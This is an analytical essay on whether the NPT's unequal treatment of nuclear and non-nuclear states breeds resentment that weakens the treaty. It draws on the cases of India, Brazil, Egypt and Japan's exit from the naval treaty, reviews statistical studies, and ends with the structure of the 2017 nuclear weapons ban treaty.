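A government's dissatisfaction could affect its behaviour in several ways. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, sorts the arguments about whether progress on disarmament helps non-proliferation into five groups: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. His International Security policy brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, gives examples of some, and Tannenwald's cases can illustrate the others.

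- **Security.** A state may want the bomb because a nuclear-weapon state threatens it. Indian elites often cite China's weapons as a reason India needed its own.
- **Institutions.** A state can use the rules of a forum to bargain. After exporters exempted India, Pakistan blocked talks on bomb material in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus.
- **Norms.** A state may feel less bound to accept the Additional Protocol if it thinks the five broke the original bargain.
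- **Domestic politics.** Leaders can win support by defending national rights. When Argentina announced that it would reopen an enrichment plant, President Cristina Kirchner described this as recovering a right the country should never have given up.
- **Psychology.** Anger at unequal treatment may lead a government to withhold help in enforcing the NPT, even though it would be worse off if other states got the bomb.

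These causes can lead to proliferation directly or indirectly. The link is direct when a nuclear-weapon state's actions make another state seek the bomb. It is indirect when other states grow less willing to enforce the rules, which makes it easier for a determined violator to succeed, even one that doesn't care about fairness.

Cuts to the American arsenal could also encourage proliferation. The United States protects 31 countries with its nuclear weapons, according to an Arms Control Association article, and some of them might want their own if that protection seemed weaker. Knopf replies that allies judge American promises more by the quality of the relationship and by regular consultation than by the number of warheads.

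He concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament would probably help non-proliferation, but only modestly. He reasons, in part, that some link probably exists because the arguments against one do not apply to every state. This inference is rather weak because it shows only that disarmament could matter to some states, not that it has. Disarmament could also make allies more likely to seek nuclear weapons, which could cancel the benefit.

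Knopf's argument is also mostly about the broken promise to disarm. Even if he is right that steps toward disarmament would win cooperation, other states might have accepted the two-tier rules without much resentment if the five nuclear-weapon states had kept that promise.

### What a resentful state might do

Resentment of unequal rules could show up in states' behaviour in at least seven ways. Each has other possible causes, so the behaviour alone is not enough to show that resentment was responsible.

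| Behaviour | Evidence that resentment caused it | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Officials cite the unequal rules in private, and the state joins similar treaties with equal rules | It wants the weapon or has an armed rival |
| Refusing new inspection duties | It accepts equally intrusive inspections when they bind the five too | Cost, trade secrets, or something to hide |
| Withholding support for enforcement | It votes more firmly against violators after the five keep a promise | Trade or friendship with the violator |
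| Blocking consensus | It objects to an unequal duty and drops the objection once the text changes | A regional dispute |
| Hedging, or getting close to a bomb without building one | Its programme grows after a discriminatory decision, with no new threat | Fear of a neighbour, doubts about an ally, or plans to sell fuel |
| Building a rival treaty | The founders cite the NPT's inequality and put less effort into the NPT | They hope to strengthen the NPT |
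| Leaving | Similar states that face the same threats but less discrimination stay | It wants the bomb or wants inspectors gone |

A player who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game takes away the proposer's money too, but a state that leaves the NPT does not reduce the American arsenal, and it may prompt its neighbours to leave as well. Abstaining on a sanctions resolution or refusing an extra inspection harms the resentful state much less and still annoys the states it resents. Resentment should therefore appear in votes and refusals long before it leads to withdrawal. A treaty could keep nearly all its members while becoming steadily harder to strengthen, so membership figures are a poor measure of the harm.

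### The case for tolerating unfairness

Ford (2011) argues in *Haves and Have-Nots* that the complaint about unfairness misunderstands the purpose of non-proliferation. States have always tried to keep military advantages to themselves. The Byzantines guarded the recipe for Greek fire, a burning liquid they projected at enemies, and their rivals presumably wanted it without calling the secrecy unjust. Ford thinks that if nuclear weapons are different because they could destroy civilisation, fairness matters less. An unequal arrangement that prevents such a catastrophe is "a perfectly good solution", and giving the bomb to more countries would make the world fairer but more dangerous.

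Ford also sees a contradiction in the critics' position. They say nuclear weapons give their owners an unfair advantage, but many of them also say the weapons are useless and can safely be given up. The main argument for abolishing nuclear weapons is that they are dangerous in anyone's hands, and that argument does not depend on how they are distributed among states. Ford concludes that non-proliferation would remain morally sound even if complete disarmament proved impossible.

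In *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the "Credibility Thesis"* (2009), Ford also disputes the belief that proliferation is hard to stop because the five nuclear-weapon states lack credibility on disarmament. *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* (Ford, 2010) observed that proliferation had worsened over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals shrank enormously. Barack Obama had endorsed a world without nuclear weapons in 2009, and Ford could find little that other states had done in return. He attributed the new sanctions on Iran mainly to Iran's own behavior, since it had been building a secret enrichment plant near Qom.

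People who believe that disarmament brings cooperation can always answer that the United States should have disarmed more. Ford calls this argument unfalsifiable because they can keep making it until the last warhead is gone. He recalls senior diplomats from Brazil and South Africa saying that American cuts had not brought cooperation because the United States had made them for the wrong reasons.

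A more cynical argument is that states complain of unfairness to hide other interests. A government may dislike inspections because they cost money or expose commercial secrets, but call them discriminatory because that objection sounds better in public. Complaining takes little effort and sometimes wins concessions, so even a government content with the treaty has some reason to do it. On this view, decades of protest at review conferences are very weak evidence of how much anyone resents the treaty.

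### Replies to the sceptics

Ford's moral argument is strong against a state that cites unfairness as a reason to build its own bomb. But it justifies keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small better than it justifies the rest of the NPT. Preventing nuclear war does not obviously require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to keep thousands of warheads or leave most of their civil plants uninspected. Nuclear weapons can also be useful to each state that owns them while endangering everyone collectively, which removes much of the contradiction Ford finds.

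A rule can be defensible and still cause resentment. Ford accepts that complaints about unfairness will affect diplomacy, whether or not they are sincere. Even if preventing catastrophe matters more than fairness, states' sense of fairness matters for practical reasons if prevention needs help from those that feel wronged.

The foreign policy analyst David Shorr, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, expected arms cuts to help win other countries' support for pressure on Iran and North Korea. He knew nobody who expected the cuts to change those two governments' minds. The failure of disarmament to change them is therefore a weaker objection than it seems. Researchers could test Shorr's view by looking at how third countries vote and whether they enforce sanctions.

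Knopf says that non-nuclear-weapon states pay less attention to the number of warheads than to signs that the five nuclear-weapon states intend to keep some forever. Ford could fairly call this another change in the terms. But the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps in 2000, so both sides have a list written in advance. One of those steps is American ratification of the test ban treaty. The United States has not ratified it, so nobody knows how much cooperation ratification would bring.

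Tannenwald answers the charge of cynicism by pointing out that many states not seeking nuclear weapons make the same complaints, so the complaints are not just cover for a bomb programme. They could still be cover for other interests, such as South Korea's ambition to sell nuclear fuel technology abroad. Grotto, in *Why Do States That Oppose Nuclear Proliferation Resist New Nonproliferation Obligations?*, concludes that some progress on disarmament may be necessary to win certain countries' support for new measures, but may not be enough if their security and economic worries remain.

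A state can call a treaty discriminatory even if the treaty does not leave it worse off. In *New Left Review*, Norman Dombey quotes a note in which the French embassy complained that the draft NPT sanctioned "the supremacy of some countries over the rest". France already had the bomb, and the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state. France may have objected on principle, or because it wanted to avoid an arrangement designed by the two superpowers.

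Even an insincere complaint can weaken a treaty if other governments believe it. In his paper for the same project as Müller's, George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment argued that Iran's appeals to fairness helped turn a dispute about whether it had obeyed the rules into a negotiation between equals. The appeals were persuasive partly because many other states already thought the NPT unequal.

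### Telling a grievance from a pretext

The best test would remove the unfairness while leaving the state's own burden unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new inspection scheme would bring every state a safety benefit of 4, and that being inspected is a burden of 3. A non-nuclear-weapon state that must accept inspection gains 1, while an exempt nuclear-weapon state gains 4. In the Fehr–Schmidt model with $\alpha = 0.5$, the inspected state values this at $1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$, where 3 is the gap between the two states' gains, and refuses.

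Now suppose the nuclear-weapon state agrees to the same inspections, and that this makes nobody safer because that state is already allowed to have the bomb. Both states now gain 1, and the one that refused before accepts. Its own costs and benefits are the same as before, so only a dislike of unequal treatment explains the change.

Another state gives the same speeches about discrimination, but it would lose 5 from inspection because it has something to hide. Accepting would leave it 1 worse off whether or not the nuclear-weapon state also accepts inspection, so it refuses both offers and will probably find a new objection. The two states look the same until someone offers equal inspection.

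The effect of a real offer is usually hard to isolate. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to inspectors, which partly answered West German complaints, and West Germany later joined the NPT. But West Germany had also won other concessions, so it is unclear how much Johnson's offer affected its decision.

Without such an offer, only weaker signs of sincerity are available. A sincere government is more likely to say beforehand what would satisfy it, and to keep its word once its demands are met. It should also object to special treatment for its friends and be willing to give something up for its position. A government using a pretext will tend to accept unequal rules that favour it.

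Many governments would probably fall between these two cases. If people sincerely adopt the standards of fairness that suit them, as Knopf and colleagues suggest, a government can have a commercial reason to avoid inspections and still be angry that others escape them. An equal offer would then win only partial cooperation.

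## Evidence on what unequal status has cost the NPT

Most of the evidence comes from states that complained of discrimination but also had other reasons for what they did. It is hard to tell whether discrimination was a real motive or a pretext, because governments have rarely offered equal treatment in a way that would test this. The main NPT cases are India, Brazil and Egypt. Japan's exit from a naval treaty in the 1930s is also useful because it shows a resentful state actually leaving an unequal agreement.

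### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests in *Foreign Affairs* in an article titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He argued that most of the world, from Vancouver to Vladivostok, had the protection of a nuclear power, while Africa and southern Asia did not. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He also asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT safer.

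Singh complained that the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 had permanently legitimised the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. If the world had not formally legitimised nuclear weapons, he wrote, India could have kept its nuclear option without openly arming itself. He also objected to the 1996 test ban treaty, which cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The list included India even though it had already said it would not join, and Singh regarded this requirement as coercion.

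The dates partly fit his account. In December 1995, seven months after the extension, American satellites spotted India preparing a test, and India called it off under American pressure. In a 2016 chapter on the Brookings website, Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the 1998 tests, traces the tests to "long-festering differences" over the rules.

But Singh writes at least as much about China and Pakistan in his article. China had fought India in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964 and later helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. India sought security guarantees in the 1960s but got none. In a newspaper article that August, Singh (1998) again stressed that India's security had worsened in the 1990s.

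Some Indians rejected both explanations. A critic in Himal Southasian argued that relations with China had improved and that the nuclear threat to India had fallen before the tests. Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party had wanted the bomb for decades and tested it within two months of taking office. Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* points to wider causes: a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and a strong public desire for international recognition. That desire is itself a kind of grievance, since it concerns India's rank.

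A state that sincerely objects to unequal rules should be willing to join treaties that bind all their members equally. As Singh pointed out, India was an original party to both the biological and the chemical weapons bans. It finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2009. This is good evidence that the NPT's division into two classes of states mattered to India.

India's later conduct suggests that it objected to its own place in the NPT's unequal system at least as much as it objected to unequal status in principle. It refused to join the test ban treaty, which applies the same rule to every party. Singh argued that the five nuclear-weapon states had already carried out more than 2,000 tests, so an equal rule would preserve the existing inequality. In 2008, India accepted an exemption from the exporters' usual conditions for nuclear trade, which Pakistan did not get.

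Inequality probably contributed to India's refusal to join the NPT, but China's bomb gave India a reason to keep the option of building its own under any treaty that let China stay armed. A treaty that disarmed China would have removed both the unfairness and much of the threat, so we cannot tell from India's case which mattered more. Recognising India as a sixth nuclear-weapon state would have satisfied India but given every other non-nuclear-weapon state more to complain about.

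### Brazil and the Additional Protocol

Ordinary IAEA safeguards mainly check that a state is not diverting the nuclear material it has declared. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted as a model in 1997, helps inspectors look for material and activities the state has not declared. By 2025 more than 140 states had brought a protocol into force, but Brazil had not signed one.

Brazil gave its reason in its 2008 National Defence Strategy, which said it would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on their own disarmament. Miller and colleagues quote a Brazilian expert who described the NPT system as a "politically driven tool" that the United States used to dictate the rules. The case is unusually clear because the government put in writing what it would withhold and what would change its position, and then acted accordingly.

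Brazil has other reasons to limit inspectors' access. Its navy developed the country's uranium centrifuges and wants a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 Brazil, citing trade secrets, denied inspectors a full view of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant until the two sides reached a compromise. The Additional Protocol would give inspectors wider access around such sites.

Brazil also says it already accepts more scrutiny than most countries. Since 1991 Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency through which each inspects the other's nuclear plants, alongside the IAEA. Argentina has not accepted the protocol either. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to treat the joint inspection arrangement as a temporary substitute for the protocol when its members consider selling enrichment technology, which gave both countries less reason to accept the protocol.

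Brazil's record under the CWC is a rough test of its sincerity. Brazil accepts routine inspections of its chemical industry, and any other party could demand a challenge inspection in Brazil. So Brazil does not object to intrusive inspection when the rules bind everyone. The comparison is limited evidence, though, because no party has ever requested a challenge inspection and Brazil has no chemical project as sensitive as the submarine.

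Other states bargain in a similar way. Scheinman (2020), in *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, writes that non-nuclear-weapon states withhold support for new measures to win commitments on disarmament. He names three proposals that have stalled after years of debate:

- making the Additional Protocol the standard for inspection or nuclear trade;
- discouraging abuse of the NPT's withdrawal clause;
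- limiting the spread of enrichment and reprocessing.

This is a former American non-proliferation envoy's judgement, and he does not measure how much support disarmament would win. But it is a plausible account of the NPT's largest loss from the dispute. A government that felt no anger could also bargain this way, simply because it has something the five nuclear-weapon states want.

### Egypt, Israel and the chemical ban

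Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 and has spent much of the time since trying to get Israel to join. It refuses to join the CWC until Israel does. Egypt objects that Washington tolerates Israel staying outside the NPT, where it has no duties under the treaty and no special rights either. This complaint differs from Brazil's, and it would remain even if the five nuclear-weapon states opened all their civil plants to inspectors.

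On 29 April 2013, the Egyptian delegation walked out of a Geneva meeting to prepare for the next NPT review conference, after a promised 2012 conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction did not take place. Egypt argued that it could not keep attending meetings and agreeing on outcomes that nobody carried out. The walkout broke no obligation under the treaty. The meeting went on without Egypt, which returned for the next one in 2014.

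The walkout is fairly good evidence of frustration over a broken promise, since the promise was specific and Egypt had bargained for it. Egypt's refusal to join the CWC is more ambiguous, because Egypt used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s and may want to keep a chemical option for its own sake. Israel has also not ratified the CWC, so Egypt would be accepting a ban that does not bind its neighbour.

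Syria also used to link chemical weapons to Israel's nuclear arsenal. It dropped that condition in 2013, when it joined the CWC to avoid American air strikes, even though Israel had conceded nothing. This shows that a government can abandon such a condition when the consequences of keeping it get worse, though it doesn't prove that the argument was insincere.

If Egypt's stated reason for staying out of the CWC is sincere, nuclear inequality has harmed that treaty too. It has kept out one of the largest states in the Middle East over a dispute that the CWC's own equal rules cannot settle.

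### Japan and the naval ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of five powers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy were allowed less.

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total instead of 60 because its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be $10/7 \approx 1.43$ times the size of Japan's at 70 per cent, just below that threshold, and $10/6 \approx 1.67$ times its size at 60 per cent. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that its delegates would settle for 60.

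In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which would make an attack on Japan harder. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, also thought Japan could not afford an arms race with a much richer country.

Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, gave Japan close to 70 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The opposition accused the government of overriding the navy, and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the main naval powers, but Britain and the United States refused. On 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at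 the end of 1936.

The battleship ratio had not changed since 1922, so it alone cannot explain why Japan left the naval treaties when it did. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, and officers who opposed the treaties had pushed out many who supported them. The ratio was easy for these officers to campaign against as a national insult. Resentment of it probably helped them win the argument at home, but they also wanted a bigger fleet for the wars they expected.

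Equal limits would not have been neutral either. The United States had to guard two oceans and Japan only one, so equal fleets would have left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Japan's policy, like India's, fit both its sense of fairness and its military interest.

Leaving the naval treaties turned out badly for Japan. In July 1940 Congress ordered an expansion of the US Navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match. The 60 per cent limit had held back the richer United States more than it had held back Japan. Japan's choice looks a little like rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game, except that its navy did not think it was making a sacrifice. It was planning battleships larger than any American one and hoped their quality would make up for having fewer ships.

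Few NPT members are in the position Japan was in during 1934. Most could not build a bomb soon or do not want one, so they would gain little by leaving. Resentment of unequal rules is probably most dangerous in the few states that are strong enough to act on it and have a military reason to do so.

### What the statistics measure

Both sides can find support in events since 1990. Scheinman notes that the American and Russian arsenals shrank while Iran and North Korea sped up their secret programmes and India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. In the same years, South Africa gave up its bombs, the parties extended the NPT and the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. With so few cases of proliferation, either side can easily pick the ones that suit its argument.

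In his 2013 brief for International Security, Knopf wrote that nobody had yet proved that past arms cuts and non-proliferation were uncorrelated. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, looked for a correlation using data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011. He compared arsenal size with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without the bomb, and how states voted on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence that arsenal size was related to any of these outcomes, and the result was the same when he measured the arsenal in other ways.

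Kroenig's data cover a very large change in the American stockpile, which rose to about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to roughly 5,000 by 2011. His result counts against the claim that cutting warheads wins cooperation. It is weaker evidence on fairness, partly because a warhead count does not capture the signs of long-term intent that matter most in Knopf's argument. The first 25 years of the data also come before the NPT took effect, when there was not yet a disarmament promise to break. And only 15 states vote in the Security Council at a time, five of them permanent members, so Brazil and Egypt seldom appear in the voting data.

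A deeper problem is that the same five states have had the same exemption from the NPT's ban since 1970. A statistical study can compare years with many warheads to years with few, but it can't compare unequal years to equal ones, because the NPT has never been an equal treaty. Kroenig's data can therefore be used to test whether disarmament increases support, but not to measure the harm done by the two-tier rule itself.

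Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) reached a similar view of the wider research, finding "little systematic evidence" that nuclear postures and policies meaningfully affect the spread of nuclear weapons. The two conclusions share an author, so they are not fully independent.

Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, tested something closer to resentment. Pessimists say that nuclear-weapon states and the rest are drifting apart in what they want from the treaty. Barnum and Lo treated the statements that countries make at review conferences as if they were party manifestos and estimated each country's position with a method called Wordfish. It models how often each word appears:

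$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \alpha_i + \psi_j + \beta_j\,\theta_i.$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the expected number of times that word $j$ appears in statement $i$. The term $\alpha_i$ adjusts for the length of the statement, and $\psi_j$ for how common the word is. The term $\theta_i$ is the country's position, and $\beta_j$ measures how strongly a word separates one end of the scale from the other. If some delegations use "disarmament" a lot and "compliance" very little, and others do the reverse, the method will tend to place them at opposite ends. Researchers can then check whether the gap between two groups grows over time.

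Barnum and Lo did not find the growing divergence that the pessimists describe. This is useful evidence against the idea that anger has been steadily building, though a stable gap can still be wide. The method measures what delegates say, and a government could quietly stop helping to enforce the treaty while giving the same speech every five years. The study also came out before the failed conferences of 2022 and 2026.

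Surveys provide limited evidence here because survey experiments about nuclear weapons mostly ask members of the public whether they would approve of using the weapons or joining a ban, whereas a small number of officials decide whether to accept the Additional Protocol. The bargaining games with experienced policymakers are more relevant, but they involved money, not treaties. A better study would randomly assign officials from non-nuclear-weapon states to be told either that the five nuclear-weapon states had taken a disarmament step or that they had not, then ask which new duties the officials would recommend. Even that study would record only what officials intended to recommend, and their governments might act differently.

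### Why the treaty has lasted

Nearly every state belongs to the NPT, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Several scholars think this shows that predictions of the treaty's collapse are wrong. Liviu Horovitz argued in 2015 that collapse is unlikely, largely because the great powers want to keep the treaty. Michal Smetana and Joseph O'Mahoney went further in 2022 and called it "antifragile", meaning that disputes and crises have tended to improve it.

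After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After inspectors found Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol. Both measures strengthened the treaty, but they put most of the new burdens on states without nuclear weapons. This made the treaty less equal, which may be why further measures are harder to agree on.

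Membership is also an imperfect measure of support. Pretorius and Sauer (2022) point out in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* that states may stay in an institution out of self-interest, habit or fear after they stop seeing it as legitimate. They think non-nuclear-weapon states could justifiably leave the NPT to put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states. By their figures, states have decided to leave international organisations some 200 times since 1945, and a third of all the organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist. The NPT looks unusually durable by comparison, with one announced departure in more than half a century, whatever its members think of it.

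A state that has lost interest in the NPT might remain a member but send fewer people to its conferences. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that delegations at the 2026 review conference were smaller and less senior than usual, and that only four countries sent a minister to give their opening statement. The article treats this as gradual disengagement, but also notes that small delegations have limited resources and that nobody expected much from the meeting. Low attendance also has a precedent, as *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) reports that many states at first sent nobody to the review conferences.

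Gibbons and Herzog (2022), in *Durable institution under fire?*, are less confident about the NPT's future. They credit the treaty with a great deal, since more than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons but only nine have them. They attribute its success to wide membership, adaptability, enforcement and fairness, and expect that losing any of these would seriously damage the treaty over time. American and Soviet leadership, and later American leadership alone, helped supply these features. Gibbons and Herzog doubt that several rival powers will supply them as effectively, although they think such a world might give smaller states more say and so make the treaty somewhat fairer.

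Of the four explanations for the NPT's success, fairness is the weakest. Gibbons and Herzog support it mostly with research on other kinds of agreement, such as environmental ones. The NPT has had two classes of member from the start, and by their own account it worked well for fifty years. Either a treaty can succeed without much fairness, or the NPT was fair enough for most of its members.

There is a case for the second possibility. *The Nonproliferation Complex* recounts the political scientist Joseph Nye's 1986 argument that unequal possession of nuclear weapons could be morally acceptable under certain conditions, one of which was that the owners took steps to rely on the weapons less. He assumed that spreading them more evenly, or trying to abolish them in the world as it was, would make nuclear war more likely. Many governments may have reasoned similarly. If so, their acceptance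 of the inequality could weaken as the five nuclear-weapon states rely on these weapons more.

### Deadlock under equal rules

The biological and chemical weapons bans treat their members equally, yet their members also reach deadlock. The NPT's failed conferences are therefore not proof that its inequality is destroying it, though people often cite them as such.

From 1995 to 2001 the BWC's parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the treaty. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. The talks collapsed, and the review conference that winter was suspended on its last day and resumed a year later. The BWC still has no inspectors. As of late 2026, the working group making a new attempt had not adopted a substantive report.

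The strongest military power blocked inspections under the BWC, an equal treaty, and gave reasons much like Brazil's. The NPT, though unequal, has far better inspections than the BWC.

The CWC's review conferences of 2018 and 2023 also ended without an agreed report, because Russia and a few others would not accept what most parties wanted to say about Syria's use of chemical weapons. The convention kept working, partly because its members can make decisions by vote. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who had carried out chemical attacks.

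| Treaty | Review conferences held by 2026 | Ended without an agreed final document on the review |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 11 | 7 (1980, 1990, 1995, 2005, 2015, 2022, 2026) |
| CWC | 5 | 2 (2018, 2023) |

Sixty-four per cent of NPT conferences have failed, including the 1995 conference, which extended the treaty but could not agree on a review of how states had carried it out. The rate for the CWC is 40 per cent, but it has held only five conferences, so one more failure would have made the rates almost the same. The subjects of the disputes are more informative than the rates. Under both treaties, recent conferences have failed mainly over wars and accusations against particular states. Chatham House reports that Iran, Russia and China blocked the last attempt in 2026 to agree on procedure alone. Of these, Russia and China are nuclear-weapon states.

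Deadlock alone is therefore weak evidence of the effects of discrimination, and so is bargaining over linked promises. Non-aligned states bargain this way even in the BWC, an equal treaty, where they hold back on verification until they get progress on technology. Stronger evidence would be a state that refuses a duty under the NPT but accepts a similar one under an equal treaty, and Brazil is the closest example.

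### Ranking the kinds of damage

Leaving would do the most harm, and Iran is the state most likely to do it. In September 2026, 130 Iranian lawmakers called for withdrawal, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. They complained of "structural discrimination", but their four main reasons were more specific:

- international bodies had failed to protect Iran's nuclear plants;
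- enemies had attacked the plants and killed Iranian scientists;
- Iran had not received the civil benefits the treaty promises;
- inspections had served as a cover for spying and political pressure.

Euronews likewise connects the November debate to the American aim of stopping any Iranian nuclear programme. Iran's foreign ministry said in early October that the country would keep its obligations as long as it remained a member, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Brazil and Egypt face the same unequal rules, but nobody has bombed their nuclear plants and neither is preparing to leave. If Iran leaves, the attacks will explain its decision better than the treaty's two classes of member.

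The table ranks seven kinds of behaviour by the strength of the evidence that a grievance about the NPT contributed to them, starting with the strongest.

| Rank | Behaviour | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building a rival treaty | The states behind the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons cited the lack of disarmament, and few of them want a bomb | It may not harm the NPT |
| 2 | Refusing new inspection duties | Brazil made disarmament a written condition | Brazil also has centrifuges and a submarine project to protect |
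| 3 | Staying out | India joined both equal bans but not the NPT | India feared China and later accepted special treatment |
| 4 | Blocking consensus or walking out | Egypt left a meeting in 2013 over a specific broken promise | The dispute was about Israel, and later conferences failed mainly over wars |
| 5 | Hedging | Brazil and Iran defend enrichment as a right | Both have commercial or military reasons to enrich |
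| 6 | Withholding support for enforcement | Diplomats say that unfairness makes states less willing to help | Kroenig found no link between the American arsenal and Security Council votes |
| 7 | Leaving | Iranian lawmakers mention discrimination | Iran has been bombed, and North Korea wanted nuclear weapons |

In the two best-supported cases, the complaint is mainly about the broken promise to disarm. Brazil's condition was progress on disarmament, and it did not ask the five nuclear-weapon states to accept the same inspections. India is the only strong case in which a state objected to the treaty's division of states into two classes, and it objected before the five had time to break their promise.

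## The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons for all

Some of the states most frustrated with the NPT wrote a second treaty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states voted to adopt on 7 July 2017, entered into force on 22 January 2021. It bans nuclear weapons for every party on the same terms, as the BWC and the CWC do for biological and chemical weapons. It binds only the states that join it, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). Its members therefore overstated its reach in a 2022 declaration, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, when they said that nuclear weapons were now "explicitly and comprehensively prohibited by international law", as biological and chemical weapons had long been.

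Under Article 1, a party may never develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, transfer or receive them, or use or threaten to use them. Two more prohibitions matter mainly to allies of nuclear-armed states. A party may not let another country station nuclear weapons on its territory, as Germany and Italy do, and it may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. A government that asked Washington to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf would probably breach the second of these prohibitions. Parties may still have alliances with nuclear-armed states, and the Philippines and Thailand, both American treaty allies, are parties.

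The treaty allows no reservations, so a nuclear-armed state could not join and claim exceptions for itself, as several did with the protocols to nuclear-weapon-free zones. Two-thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, and no state can veto one. Withdrawal takes twelve months, compared with three under the NPT, and a state that is in an armed conflict when the twelve months end remains bound until it is no longer a party to the conflict.

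### From Oslo to New York

In 2010 the NPT's members jointly expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences on the subject in Oslo (March 2013), Nayarit (February 2014) and Vienna (December 2014). Doctors, relief agencies and scientists described what a nuclear explosion would do, and the Oslo conference concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the victims. The five nuclear-weapon states boycotted the first two meetings. The United States and Britain attended the third, along with more than 150 other states.

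These meetings gave countries without nuclear weapons a stronger claim to a say in disarmament, whatever the NPT had promised them, because smoke from a distant nuclear war could ruin their harvests. In Vienna, Austria pledged to work to close what supporters call a "legal gap". The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains that the NPT does not expressly outlaw nuclear weapons, although supporters argue that using them would violate the laws of war.

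The failure of the 2015 NPT review conference helped persuade many governments to stop waiting for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to disarm. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations. The talks followed the Assembly's rules, which allow majority votes, so no state could block the text as it could at an NPT conference. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the single vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained.

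Negotiators finished the 2017 treaty in about four weeks of meetings because none of the participating states had nuclear weapons to give up. The chemical weapons ban took more than two decades, largely because it needed the consent of states with large stockpiles.

### Two ways for a nuclear-armed state to join

A nuclear-armed state can join the TPNW before or after destroying its weapons. This makes the TPNW more flexible than the NPT for India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which cannot be NPT members in good standing while they have nuclear weapons.

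| | Destroy, then join (Article 4(1)) | Join, then destroy (Article 4(2)) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on joining | None | The state takes them off operational status immediately |
| Plan | None required; the state helps an international authority verify that its programme has gone for good | The state submits a binding timetable within 60 days, negotiates it with the authority, and seeks the other parties' approval |
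| Deadline for destruction | Before joining | Ten years at most, with one possible extension of up to five |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | Talks begin within 180 days; in force within 18 months of joining | Talks begin by the time destruction is complete; in force within 18 months of the start of talks |

The treaty left its parties to set the deadline for destroying nuclear weapons. They chose ten years in 2022, after South Africa took the lead on the question, according to Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. States that host another country's weapons have 90 days to get them removed. The 90-day limit is much stricter than the one proposed in Ban Monitor's *Setting the deadline for nuclear weapon destruction under the TPNW*, which suggested up to three years for hosts and ten for owners.

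The CWC allowed the same ten years plus five, and both Russia and the United States missed the deadline. Nuclear warheads might be easier to eliminate in that time. Each country has roughly 5,500, including retired ones, so finishing in ten years would mean dismantling about 550 a year. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 a year in the early 1990s. Converting or closing the factories and laboratories, which the 2017 treaty also requires, could take longer.

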